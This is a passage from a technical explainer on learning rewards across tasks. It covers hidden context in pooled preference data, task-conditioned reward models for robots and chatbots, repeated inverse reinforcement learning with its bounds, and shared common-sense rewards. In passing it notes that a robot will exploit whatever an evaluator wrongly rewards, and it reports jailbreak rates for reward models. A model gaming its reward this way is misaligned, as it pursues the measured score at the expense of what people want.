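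*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test with much less feedback, in which five volunteers had 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to open a window. PEBBLE, which learns the reward from scratch, struggled with so few comparisons. A method that started with a rule-of-thumb reward and learned a correction to it reached higher success rates sooner. The volunteers saw a reward total above each clip, which made the comparisons easier than judging from the clips alone.

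Collecting demonstrations can take just as much effort. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a grid world, single-task methods needed hundreds of demonstrations, while a method that linked the tasks needed only one for a new task.

Starting again for each task is still right if the rewards are unrelated. By the inequality above, it is also better for any task with plenty of its own data. Google Maps, for example, has such a large record of trips that it would gain little from knowing how its users cook. Fitting each task separately also keeps mistakes from spreading between tasks, so a wrong conclusion about the woman's stretching cannot affect her dinner.

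### A pooled reward depends on the schedule

Suppose the robot pools its data instead. It sometimes asks the woman whether she would rather stretch or cook. She always chooses stretching in exercise sessions and cooking in cooking sessions. Exercise sessions supply 70 per cent of the recorded choices.

Write d for R(stretching) − R(cooking). With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives stretching the probability σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and training maximises the average log-probability of her answers:

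0.7 log σ(d) + 0.3 log(1 − σ(d))

The maximum is at σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The robot therefore gives stretching a lead of 0.85 everywhere. This is wrong in every cooking session, where the robot will suggest stretching even when the onions are burning. In exercise sessions it ranks the options correctly but gives only a 70 per cent probability to a choice she always makes.

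More data won't help, because a million choices in the same proportions still give d = 0.85. But if exercise sessions supply only 40 per cent of the choices, d becomes log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, and the robot is wrong in every exercise session instead. The fitted number depends on how often the robot recorded each kind of session, not on how much she likes either activity.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is the kind of session. In a dataset from many people, it may be who gave each answer.

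They proved that, with unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, which scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. Under this rule, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose that in 60 per cent of sessions the woman ranks stretching first, cooking second and ironing last, and that in the other 40 per cent she ranks cooking first, ironing second and stretching last. If the robot asks only about stretching and cooking, stretching wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it also asks about ironing, stretching scores 0.6, because it beats each of the other two options 60 per cent of the time. Cooking scores 0.7, because it beats stretching 40 per cent of the time and ironing every time. The pooled reward now puts cooking above stretching, although her choices between those two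 haven't changed.

Comparisons also don't record how much she cares about each choice. In the 70/30 schedule, suppose abandoning dinner would lose her 10 points and cutting a stretching session short would lose her 1. Averaged over all sessions, cooking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and stretching 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, yet the pooled fit still ranks stretching first. Her answers would be the same if abandoning dinner lost her only 1 point. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. Pooling is safe if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, but changing the task raises the value of some options and lowers that of others.

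They measured the damage on a dataset for training chatbots, in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On new helpfulness comparisons, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half matched the raters' choices 72.6 per cent of the time. A model trained on both halves matched them 68.2 per cent of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness half 49.5 per cent, which is about chance. The model trained on both halves also scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness alone.

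Their own method predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer by conflicting standards. The method works even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used. When one version of the model ranked answers by the bottom of the range, it scored the harmful answer higher on only 13.4 per cent of the jailbreaks, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2 per cent. If a household robot predicted a wide range for high reaches, it could ask the woman what she is doing.

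### Giving the model the task as an input

A robot usually knows which task the woman is doing, so this particular context need not stay hidden. The reward can take a description of the task, g, as an extra input:

θ̂ = argmax [ ℓ₁(r_θ(·, g₁)) + … + ℓ_K(r_θ(·, g_K)) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the 70/30 example, the model can now learn a large positive d for exercise sessions and a large negative d for cooking sessions, which removes the conflict.

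This does not by itself produce transfer. If the model is a table with one column of rewards per task, the exercise data adjust only the exercise column, and the laundry column is still empty on the first laundry day. This amounts to fitting each task separately.

Transfer requires parameters that affect several tasks at once. A neural network that takes instructions as input uses many of the same parameters for "hang up the laundry" and "cook dinner", so training on cooking changes its predictions for laundry. Whether those predictions improve depends on whether the two tasks are alike in the respects that the network has picked up. Sharing parameters can therefore also cause negative transfer, where data from one task make the predictions for another worse.

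### Robot reward models on unseen tasks

Robotics researchers have widely adopted this design. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods for judging a robot's behaviour against a description of the task. Most of these methods replace a reward that engineers would otherwise have to write for each task.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. It takes a video and an instruction, and estimates at each frame how far the robot has got through the task. From expert recordings, the model learned to predict progress that rises evenly from 0 to 1. It also learned to pick the better of two recordings, such as a success over a failure, or a video that matches the instruction over one that shows a different task. Learning from these comparisons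 let the team use failed attempts that nobody had scored.

The test of Robometer used 976 new recordings from three institutions, including robots, scenes and camera angles absent from the training data. Kendall's tau measured how closely the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at each task matched the true ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean about 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The best earlier model, from *RoboReward* (2026), scored 0.50. *RoboReward* used 45,072 training examples and kept the task descriptions in its test set out of the training set.

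Robometer's rewards were also good enough to train a robot, raising its success rate on a single-stage task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. With RoboReward's rewards, the success rate reached 55 per cent, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. People only had to reset the scene between attempts. In 2017, a task of comparable length had required half an hour or more of continuous human judgement.

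Woodworth and colleagues were right that a single reward needs a lot of data, and they may have understated how much. Even a million recordings were not enough on their own. Robometer builds on a vision-language model, a network already trained on a large collection of images and text. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a different network on the same recordings without such a base, its tau was 0.01. That network was also much smaller, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Leaving failed attempts out of the training data also lowered tau, from 0.64 to 0.54.

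Since 2018, most of the work of providing data has shifted from the user to the laboratory. A laboratory collects the recordings once, and after that the user may need to provide no more than a sentence for each new task. The objection that a unified reward needs too much data holds for a robot that must learn everything from one user, but not for one that comes with a model trained on other people's recordings.

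Liang, Lin and colleagues then gave 27 evaluators a harder test in November 2026. They used 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and labelled what the robot had achieved at each moment. Robometer's tau for ranking finished attempts was 0.47, while GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with no special training for this job, scored 0.70. Three of the evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, whereas a random choice would pick that attempt in less than half.

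Judgements during an attempt were much less reliable. In attempts that went backwards or ended unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common measure of evaluator quality misses this because it only checks whether scores rise during a successful video, so a clock would get a perfect score. Putting something in the wrong place was especially hard to detect because it looks like progress unless one checks the instruction. The specialised evaluators each caught at most half of these errors. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

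These scores are good enough to choose the best of several finished attempts. Training a robot on them moment by moment is riskier, because the robot will find and exploit whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

### Language models and stated preferences

Reward models for chatbots already take the task as an input, since they read the user's prompt along with the answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether these models adjust when the prompt asks for a particular kind of answer.

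For each of the 1,097 test items, language models wrote four answers to one question in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each answer that made that answer the right one. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise definition, while a chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases, to test whether the wording mattered.

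The best of the 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In comparisons between two answers, the best model was right 69.97 per cent of the time. A model with 235 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion by only 5.45 points at picking from four. The larger model ranked the four answers the same way across all three wordings of a prompt only 16 per cent of the time.

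This test was easy in one respect, because the prompt stated the preference and the models did not have to infer it. But language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and the preferences concerned only style. The models tested were open-weight and from 2025 or earlier, and stronger recent models may do better.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied a less visible change of task. They trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models trained on weaker models' labels, but they also trained models on the original labels, which separates the effect of changing datasets from the effect of poor labels.

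A model trained on the original labels of HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, was right on 79.34 per cent of new comparisons from that dataset. On Anthropic's helpfulness data it was right on 60.98 per cent, compared with 72.64 per cent for a model trained on that data. This was one of the worse cases; the average loss from moving to another dataset was 5.22 points. Learning from a weaker model's labels added 1.15 points to the loss, or only 0.23 when training kept the model's internal representations close to their original state. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and rating instructions, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the loss.

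The experiment on hidden context also used Anthropic's helpfulness data, so the two studies can be roughly compared. All the models below judged helpfulness comparisons of this kind. The studies used different language models, so small differences mean little.

| Training data | Correct (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness only | 49.5 | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | Le and colleagues |
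| UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset | 64.7 | Le and colleagues |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.2 | Siththaranjan and colleagues |
| Anthropic, helpfulness only | 72.6 | both |

Training on a related task does better than chance but worse than training on the task itself. Adding data with a different aim lowers performance by a few points, even when the training set also includes data with the right aim.

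The input can also be examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that takes a few comparisons expressing a preference and judges new answers by it, without further training. On RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small differences in content, its accuracy rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent as the number of examples grew. The method assumes that the same standard applies to the examples and the new question. The robot would break this assumption if it used comparisons the woman made during her stretches to guide its work in the kitchen.

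### Success in general and one person's preferences

Large reward models do learn some things that are useful across tasks. Robometer can recognise when a robot has finished a job, failed at it or done the wrong one, and chatbot reward models can similarly recognise what generally makes a good answer. This gives the robot much of what it lacked when it first entered the kitchen, so the woman no longer needs to demonstrate that dinner should end up on a plate.

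But a model of general success doesn't account for her shoulder. If she asks the robot to put the plates away, the model will probably give full marks for a neat stack on the top shelf, where she can't reach it. More recordings of similar tasks wouldn't correct this, because they teach the model to judge whether a robot followed its instruction, and using either shelf counts as putting the plates away. This is the 70/30 problem again, except that the hidden context is now the person instead of the task.

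She can add "on the lower shelf" to the instruction, but she would have to think of a similar addition for every chore, and robot evaluators tend to miss wrong destinations. She could instead state her limitation once and rely on the model to apply it, although the chatbot results suggest that reward models do not reliably follow even an explicit preference about style. Personalised reward models go further by learning how much each user cares about each of a shared set of reward components.

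None of this yet produces the robot Woodworth and colleagues had in mind, one that would not need to be told about her shoulder. Such a robot has to distinguish what she does because the exercise requires it from what she does because her shoulder hurts.

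## Separating the person's preferences from the goal of the task

Woodworth and colleagues make that distinction by writing a person's reward in each task as a sum. For the woman with the stiff shoulder, the reward weights in task i are

ωᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ

Here θ is her task-independent preference, Rᵢ is the task reward, which expresses the goal of task i, and kᵢ is how much she cares about that goal relative to θ. Suppose θ contains −3 for each high reach, and the goal of the stretching session adds 5 for each arm raise on the physiotherapist's list. She then gains 2 from a prescribed raise and loses 3 from any other high reach. Her dislike of reaching is the same in both cases, so what the robot learns about it in one task can help in the next.

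### Predicting a third task

Suppose θ is −3 per high reach and −1 per minute, and the robot knows neither number. The woman needs an elastic band from the top shelf before her stretches. Reaching for it would be 2 minutes faster than waiting for the robot to bring it, but she waits. Later, while cooking, she reaches up for a pan because waiting for the robot would take 4 minutes.

She completes the task either way, so kᵢRᵢ is the same for both options and cancels. If a is what a reach costs her and b is what a minute costs her, the two choices give

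- exercise: a > 2b
- cooking: a < 4b

Avoiding a reach is therefore worth between 2 and 4 minutes to her. Now she has to hang up the laundry, and the pegs are on a high shelf. The robot can predict that she will wait if reaching for them saves less than 2 minutes, and that she will reach if it saves more than 4. If it saves between 2 and 4 minutes, the robot cannot tell which she will do, although in fact she would reach for any saving above 3.

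The robot also cannot tell whether she will do the laundry at all, even if it knows how she would hang it up. Suppose the laundry takes 10 minutes and one reach, for a total penalty of 13, and R₃ is 1 for finished laundry and 0 otherwise. She will do it only if k₃ is above 13, and the robot can't learn k₃ from anything she did during her stretches or in the kitchen.

The split works only if something constrains the task rewards. If the robot could choose every Rᵢ freely, it could move the −3 per reach from θ into every task reward without changing the sums or its predictions for the tasks it had watched. But the penalty, which comes from her bad shoulder, would then seem to be part of each task's goal, and the robot would start a new task without any penalty for reaching. The two methods that established this model avoid the problem by assuming that somebody tells the robot what each task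 rewards.

### Surprises and corrections

In Amin and colleagues' version, repeated IRL, the robot also knows the weight of each goal, so the person's total reward is θ + R. One of their examples is a self-driving car learning to park. A reward for ending in the parking space is easy to write down, but a car that maximizes only this reward may box in the cars next to it. Courtesy to other drivers belongs in θ because it applies to every drive.

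The robot receives one task after another and proposes a policy for each. The person uses θ + R to judge how far the proposal falls short of what she would have done. If the shortfall is below some tolerance ε, she accepts the proposal. Otherwise she is surprised and demonstrates the behaviour she wanted. She never has to put a number on how bad the proposal was. The robot aims to keep the total number of surprises small, however many tasks there are.

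Like any reward, θ cannot be determined from a single task. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, though. Amin and colleagues proved that two versions of θ lead to the same best policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant added to all states.

Adding a constant to θ changes no choice, as in the two-room house. Amin and colleagues show that if θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, some task can tell them apart. They set the task reward to −θ′. Someone whose preferences are θ′ then has a total reward of zero in every state, so every policy is equally good for them. For someone whose preferences are θ, the total is θ − θ′, which is not constant, so some state i has a lower total than some other state j. If the only choice is between staying in i and moving to j for good, this person has to move. Enough variety in the tasks can therefore determine θ up to a constant,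 but this doesn't show how many tasks are needed.

### When the robot chooses the tasks

It takes very few if the robot can design the tasks itself. The construction uses one reference state with a reward of 0, which the person cannot leave. In every other state she can either stay for good or go to the reference state. She stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is above 0 and leaves if it is below 0, so each demonstration shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). The robot then sets R(s) to test the midpoint of the range that is left, as in a game of guessing a number. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the true θ(s) is −0.6, the search begins like this:

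| Task | R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | What she does | Range left for θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.025 | stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |

Each task halves the range, so the number of tasks needed is at most a constant times log(1/ε), where ε is now the error allowed in each weight. Seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. The number of tasks does not depend on the number of states, because one demonstration shows what she would do from every starting point and the robot can search all the states at once.

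Similarly, in the household example, once the robot knows that avoiding a reach is worth between 2 and 4 minutes to her, the most useful next task is one in which reaching saves 3 minutes. A robot could probably arrange such a task, but it could not arrange the tasks in the proof, where it decides what standing in the hall is worth to her and she acts accordingly. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated proof works with every task reward set to zero, but the robot must then be able to redesign the environment at will.

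*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a learner that chooses from a limited set of environments and sees only one demonstration in each. The learner assigns a probability to each possible reward, then picks the environment where its best plan would, on average, fall furthest short of the plans it could make if it knew the reward. In one test, an expert in a maze walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding squares of lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze would have revealed only the nearest goal. The method located all three goals and most of the lava from demonstrations in three mazes it chose. However, the learner was inferring a single reward across all the environments, with no task reward to separate from the expert's preferences.

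### When the tasks come in any order

Usually the robot can't choose the task. The woman does the laundry when it needs doing, for example. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm handles any sequence of tasks, including one that an adversary picks to cause as many surprises as possible. It describes each policy by a list x of its feature totals, and the policy's value is (θ + R) · x. With d features, θ is a point in d-dimensional space, and the algorithm maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is certain to contain θ.

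1. Take all θ whose weights lie between −1 and 1, and enclose them in the smallest possible ellipsoid.
2. When a task arrives, use the centre c of the ellipsoid as the current guess and propose the best policy for c + R.
3. If the person lets the proposal pass, change nothing.
4. If she corrects it, compare the feature totals of her policy, x*, with those of the proposal, x. By her own reward she gains more than ε from the correction, so (θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε. By the robot's guess there was nothing to gain, so (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting one from the other gives (θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.
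5. The true θ therefore lies on a known side of a plane through c. Discard the other half, enclose what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and go back to step 2.

Because the task reward cancels in step 4, corrections from exercise, cooking and laundry can all narrow down the same θ, even though their goals are unrelated. Suppose the robot starts with the guess c = 0 and proposes that the woman reach for the elastic band, and she shows that she would rather wait the 2 minutes. The plane then cuts away every θ for which a reach is less bad than a 2-minute wait, which is the inequality from the worked example. Each later cut passes through the robot's guess at that point.

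Each correction shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), which is about 15 per cent for two features and 4 per cent for ten. The shrinking has to stop, because the cuts never remove a candidate whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Comparing the largest and smallest possible volumes gives a limit on the number of surprises:

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

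The worst-case number of surprises grows as d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features. With ε = 0.1, it is 48 for two features and 1,064 for ten. These totals cover a lifetime of tasks, but few people would put up with a robot that might need a thousand corrections to learn ten things about them.

Amin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better against an adversary, because some sequence of tasks forces any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their construction, each task concerns a single feature, and the learner has to decide whether θ plus the task reward is positive for that feature. The adversary sets the task reward so that, given everything seen so far, either answer is equally likely. The learner is therefore wrong about half the time, and each task only halves the range of possible values of θ for one feature. The robot that chose its own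 tasks also halved these ranges, but it could do so for all the features at once, and its guesses didn't count as mistakes.

The two bounds differ by a factor of about d, and newer work on a closely related problem helps to close the gap. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one a senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor applies the same criteria to every patient, though the available treatments vary. Gupta and colleagues measure the total shortfall of the recommendations instead of counting the bad ones. For suitably scaled criteria, they proved that their method keeps this total below 13√d for any number of patients, and that no method can improve on the √d scaling.

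A known task reward cancels in their argument as it does in step 4, so the result carries over to repeated IRL. With weights between −1 and 1, the upper bound is about 13d/ε surprises. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 13,000, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid algorithm. The ellipsoid algorithm has the better guarantee when ε is very small.

A robot may rarely surprise a person and still not know what she wants. If she cooks the same dinner every night, the robot can copy a single correction from then on and never learn anything that would help with the laundry. Amin and colleagues proved that once no task remains, real or imaginary, in which the robot could surprise her, it has every weight right to within ε. The robot cannot reach that point by waiting. They also considered a robot that can choose the task rewards but must stay in one environment. How precisely it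 can learn θ then depends on how much the available policies differ in their feature totals. For example, if every plan in a kitchen involves exactly one high reach, no task reward will reveal how much weight she gives to high reaches.

All of this assumes that the person demonstrates a complete policy, but a real person performs one sequence of actions. In the version for single recordings, she watches the robot act and takes over when it makes a bad move. If she started again from the beginning, she might never reach the situation the robot had mishandled. A single recording also depends on chance, so the robot averages a batch of corrections before each cut. With ten states, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires 34 corrections per batch.

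### What repeated IRL takes for granted

The guarantees rest on five assumptions:

- The robot knows the task reward in full, including how much the person cares about the goal.
- It also knows the dynamics of every environment and the features that matter.
- The person's own preferences never change, and they simply add to the task reward.
- She notices every proposal that falls short by more than ε.
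- Whenever she notices one, she demonstrates the best possible behaviour.

Amin and colleagues defend the fourth by arguing that a flaw nobody notices should hardly count as a mistake. A later paper on the problem of the two doctors, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025), addresses the fifth by letting the demonstrator sometimes choose badly. If the bad choices add up to a loss of Δ, the learner's extra loss grows only in proportion to √Δ, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features and rounds.

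The first assumption is the hardest to defend because an error in a goal's weight affects other tasks too. Suppose the robot assumes that dinner is worth 20 to the woman. Cooking it would take 10 minutes and one high reach, and she decides not to cook. If the robot already knows that each minute carries a penalty of 1 for her, it infers that a high reach carries a penalty of more than 10. In fact, she is not very hungry, so dinner is worth only 12 to her, and the reach has a penalty of 3, which brings the total penalty to 13. The robot wrongly infers a severe shoulder problem from her decision and will fetch things for her in every other task.

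### Learning by watching

Woodworth and colleagues dropped two of the five assumptions and weakened a third. Their robot has to infer the weights kᵢ along with θ. It learns from recordings of what the person did, not from corrections, and her behavior need not have been optimal. It still has to know which task she is doing and the reward for that task. They call this setting observational repeated IRL.

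Giving up corrections is a large concession to real life, because few people would stop to show a robot the right way each time it erred. It also means giving up the guarantees, since there are no surprises left to count. In their place is an optimization problem of the max-margin type, which looks for the smallest weights under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives:

minimise ‖θ‖² + B‖K − k₀‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

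subject to (θ + kᵢRᵢ) · μ(πᵢ*) ≥ (θ + kᵢRᵢ) · μ(πᵢ) + m(πᵢ*, πᵢ) − ξᵢ

The constraint has to hold for every task i and every alternative policy πᵢ. As before, μ lists the discounted feature totals of a policy, and πᵢ* is the policy the person followed. The terms do the following:

- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in θ, so the method credits the person with no stronger preferences than it needs to explain her behaviour.
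- K lists the weights k₁, k₂ and so on, and k₀ is a positive default value. The penalty B keeps each weight near the default unless the recordings suggest otherwise, on the theory that people usually do care about the task they are doing.
- m is the margin by which the observed policy has to win. It is larger for alternatives that differ more from what she did, since a slightly different plan may be nearly as good.
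- ξᵢ is the slack in task i. It lets the observed policy win by less than the margin, or even lose, at a price C. This is how the method allows for a person who makes mistakes.

There is one constraint for every possible policy, which is far too many to list, so alternative policies are added one at a time, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For any given list, standard software for quadratic problems finds the solution efficiently.

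The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Take a margin of 1 for both tasks and a price C high enough that the method uses no slack. Write r for the weight on a reach and t for the weight on a minute. Waiting for the elastic band means one reach fewer and 2 more minutes, and reaching for the pan means one reach more and 4 minutes fewer, so the constraints are

- exercise: −r + 2t ≥ 1
- cooking: r − 4t ≥ 1

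Adding them gives −2t ≥ 2, so t is at most −1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are t = −1 and r = −3, which are the true ones. This match is partly luck, as the weights depend on the margins. If the margin for cooking is 2 instead of 1, because the two options there are further apart, the answer becomes t = −1.5 and r = −4, and a reach is as bad as 2.67 extra minutes instead of 3. The two solutions therefore disagree about whether the woman would reach to save 2.8 minutes. Within the range that her choices leave open, the designer's margin determines the prediction.

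The weights kᵢ drop out of both constraints because she finishes the task either way. They matter only when the alternatives include leaving the task undone. A task the robot has never watched, such as the laundry, adds no constraints, so the best value for k₃ is the default k₀. With this method too, the robot can only guess whether she will do the laundry.

### Four volunteers and a robot on wheels

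Woodworth and colleagues tested the method on people choosing exercises to prevent repetitive strain injury. The four participants, three women and a man aged 20 to 24, were mostly students who spent their days sitting at computers. For one working week, each had about two ten-minute sessions a day with a Double robot, a screen on a wheeled stand. The robot greeted them, showed them advice from a physical therapist, and offered 16 exercises, one standing and one sitting or lying version for each of eight body parts. It gave instructions and encouragement but no physical help. Participants could ignore the advice and do whatever exercises they liked, for as long as they liked within the session.

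Each of the six sets of advice served as a task, with a positive reward for completing the recommended exercises and zero for everything else. The task's weight kᵢ represented how closely the participant followed that advice, and θ represented what the participant liked regardless of advice. For one participant, the method inferred a preference for standing exercises and exercises that work the back.

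Nobody can look up a person's true θ, so the researchers measured three other things:

- They fitted the method to a participant's first n sessions and predicted how the participant would spend the time in the next one. The error fell as n grew, with diminishing returns.
- They tracked how far the estimate of θ was from its own final value while the algorithm ran. It changed little after the sixth iteration.
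- They calculated how probable the participants' choices were under the inferred rewards. The starting point was a random policy, and the fit improved sharply after one more iteration and slowly from then on.

Only the first checks a prediction about behaviour the method had not seen. The second shows that the algorithm converges, but it could converge on a wrong answer. The third seems to use the same choices the algorithm was fitted to, and its baseline, a random policy, is very easy to beat.

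Woodworth and colleagues did not compare the method with either fall-back or with a simpler baseline, for example predicting that a participant will spend the next session like the average of the earlier ones. This prediction should also improve with more sessions. The falling error therefore shows that the method learns something about a participant, but not that splitting the reward helps.

The tasks were also very similar, since every session offered the same 16 exercises on the same mats and only the advice differed. All the participants were young and reported no health problems that would affect them in the study. The study did not test transfer from stretching to cooking, the case that motivated the work.

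### Later tests with people

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) provided a better test of whether rewards add up. In the study, 25 people walked across a virtual room that contained a path, red cubes and blue spheres. Depending on the instructions, they had to only follow the path, follow it while avoiding the cubes, follow it while collecting the spheres, or do all three. The model gave each kind of object its own reward and discount factor, and added the resulting values to predict the next step.

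Zhang and colleagues then took the weight for cubes from the task that combined path and cubes, the weight for spheres from the task that combined path and spheres, and the average of the two path weights. Rescaled to add up to 1, these predicted the weights in the full task almost perfectly:

| | Spheres | Cubes | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put together from the two simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
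| Estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

These are averages over all 25 people, so they could hide differences that cancel out. A more serious limit here is that the match held only for objects the instructions mentioned. People steered around the cubes somewhat even when not asked to, perhaps out of habit from real obstacles, but the weights on objects irrelevant to the instructions varied from task to task. In the additive model, θ represents what people do without being asked, so the experiment supports the adding up of stated goals much better than it supports a constant personal part.

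The model also predicted each step much better than a standard IRL method with one undivided reward. In the full task, its predictions were off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 for the standard method. But a version that gave every instructed goal the same weight and fitted only the discount factors was off by 30, so most of the improvement came from dividing the problem into parts and little from knowing how much each person cared about each part.

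Later work on robots that already have a policy for the task includes the comparison with starting from scratch that the 2018 study lacked. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) models the person's reward as the unknown reward behind the robot's existing policy plus a residual, and infers only the residual. The person watches the robot and takes control when it does something unwelcome. The method doesn't need to recover the old reward, because the existing policy already contains the information about it that the robot needs.

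In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a bottle, the residual method reached an average total reward of −141, compared with −231 for inferring the whole reward from the same kind of interventions and −116 for the simulated expert. The residual method also needed fewer interventions than inferring the whole reward when a human supervised driving on a simulated motorway and a real robot arm. But there were only three trials per method, and the researchers had told the supervisor what to prefer, such as keeping to the right-hand lane.

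In a household version, a robot would already know how to put plates away, and a woman would stop its arm whenever it headed for the top shelf. The residual would then be something like −3 per plate on a high shelf. Chen, Tang and colleagues learned a separate residual for each job and never tested whether a residual learned in one job would work in another.

### A shared goal and personal styles

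The same sum can also run the other way, with one task and many people. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, assume that everyone who does a task shares its goal, and that each person or style adds a reward of its own:

reward of style i = shared task reward + αᵢ × reward of style i alone

Neural networks represent the shared task reward and the reward for each individual style, and adversarial IRL trains them. A penalty keeps the style rewards small, so whatever all the demonstrations have in common tends to end up in the task reward. Chen, Paleja and colleagues criticize both versions of repeated IRL for assuming perfect knowledge of the task reward, and this method addresses that weakness. If many people demonstrate cooking, a robot might infer the task reward for cooking without being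 told it.

In a simulated balancing task with 20 different styles, the shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for ordinary adversarial IRL fitted to all the demonstrations together. In a harder task, where a one-legged robot had to move forward by hopping or crawling, the correlations were 0.94 for the shared reward and 0.89 for the pooled one. The pooled reward therefore did worse in the task with more styles. Ten students also guided a real robot arm through three table tennis strokes, which were assigned to them and so were not personal preferences. After half an hour of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls.

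Both forms of the model sort preferences by what varies in the recordings, so both can sort them wrongly. If all ten students had stiff shoulders, the model would have treated a low, careful swing as part of table tennis. If a robot only sees the woman doing chores in the hour before she leaves for work, it will mistake her hurry for a lasting dislike of losing time and rush her through Sunday dinner.

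## Learning common rules of conduct from many tasks

A robot that also watched the woman do chores on a free Sunday would be less likely to mistake her weekday hurry for a lasting preference. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) measured how much such variety matters in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They call the shared part of the reward the common-sense reward. It is a standard of conduct that applies to every task, such as handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity or closing cupboard doors. As in repeated IRL, the robot knows the goal of each task, but a neural network replaces the weighted list of features, so nobody has to decide beforehand what good conduct consists of.

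### One shared network

The method builds on adversarial IRL. Each task t has its own imitating policy πₜ and a discriminator of the form

Dₜ = exp(f + rₜ) / ( exp(f + rₜ) + πₜ(a | s) )

Dₜ is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the imitator. The known task reward is rₜ, and f is the common-sense reward, a single network that all the discriminators share. Training takes the tasks in turn and repeats three steps:

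1. Record the current policy for the task.
2. Adjust f so that the discriminator separates these recordings from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. Improve the policy, using rₜ + f as its reward.

At the start of training, f is random and would interfere with learning the task, so the method gives it little weight until the policy does well on the task reward. After training, the method adds f to the reward for a new task and trains a new agent on the sum.

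Sharing f helps because a habit specific to one task doesn't predict the demonstrator's behaviour in the others. Suppose the woman steers the robot by remote control to show it how to bring her tea. It slows down near her in 90 per cent of the recordings and passes to the left of the table in 90 per cent. The imitator does each half the time. A simple discriminator would score either habit at log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59, so f might reward passing on the left as much as slowing down.

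If we add an equal number of laundry recordings, in which she steers to the left of the table only 10 per cent of the time, the demonstrations and the imitations go left equally often over both tasks. The score for going left therefore falls to log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the score for slowing down near her stays at 0.59. Varied tasks favour the general rule but don't guarantee it, because a large network could still learn a separate rule for each task if its input shows the laundry basket.

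### From one job to several

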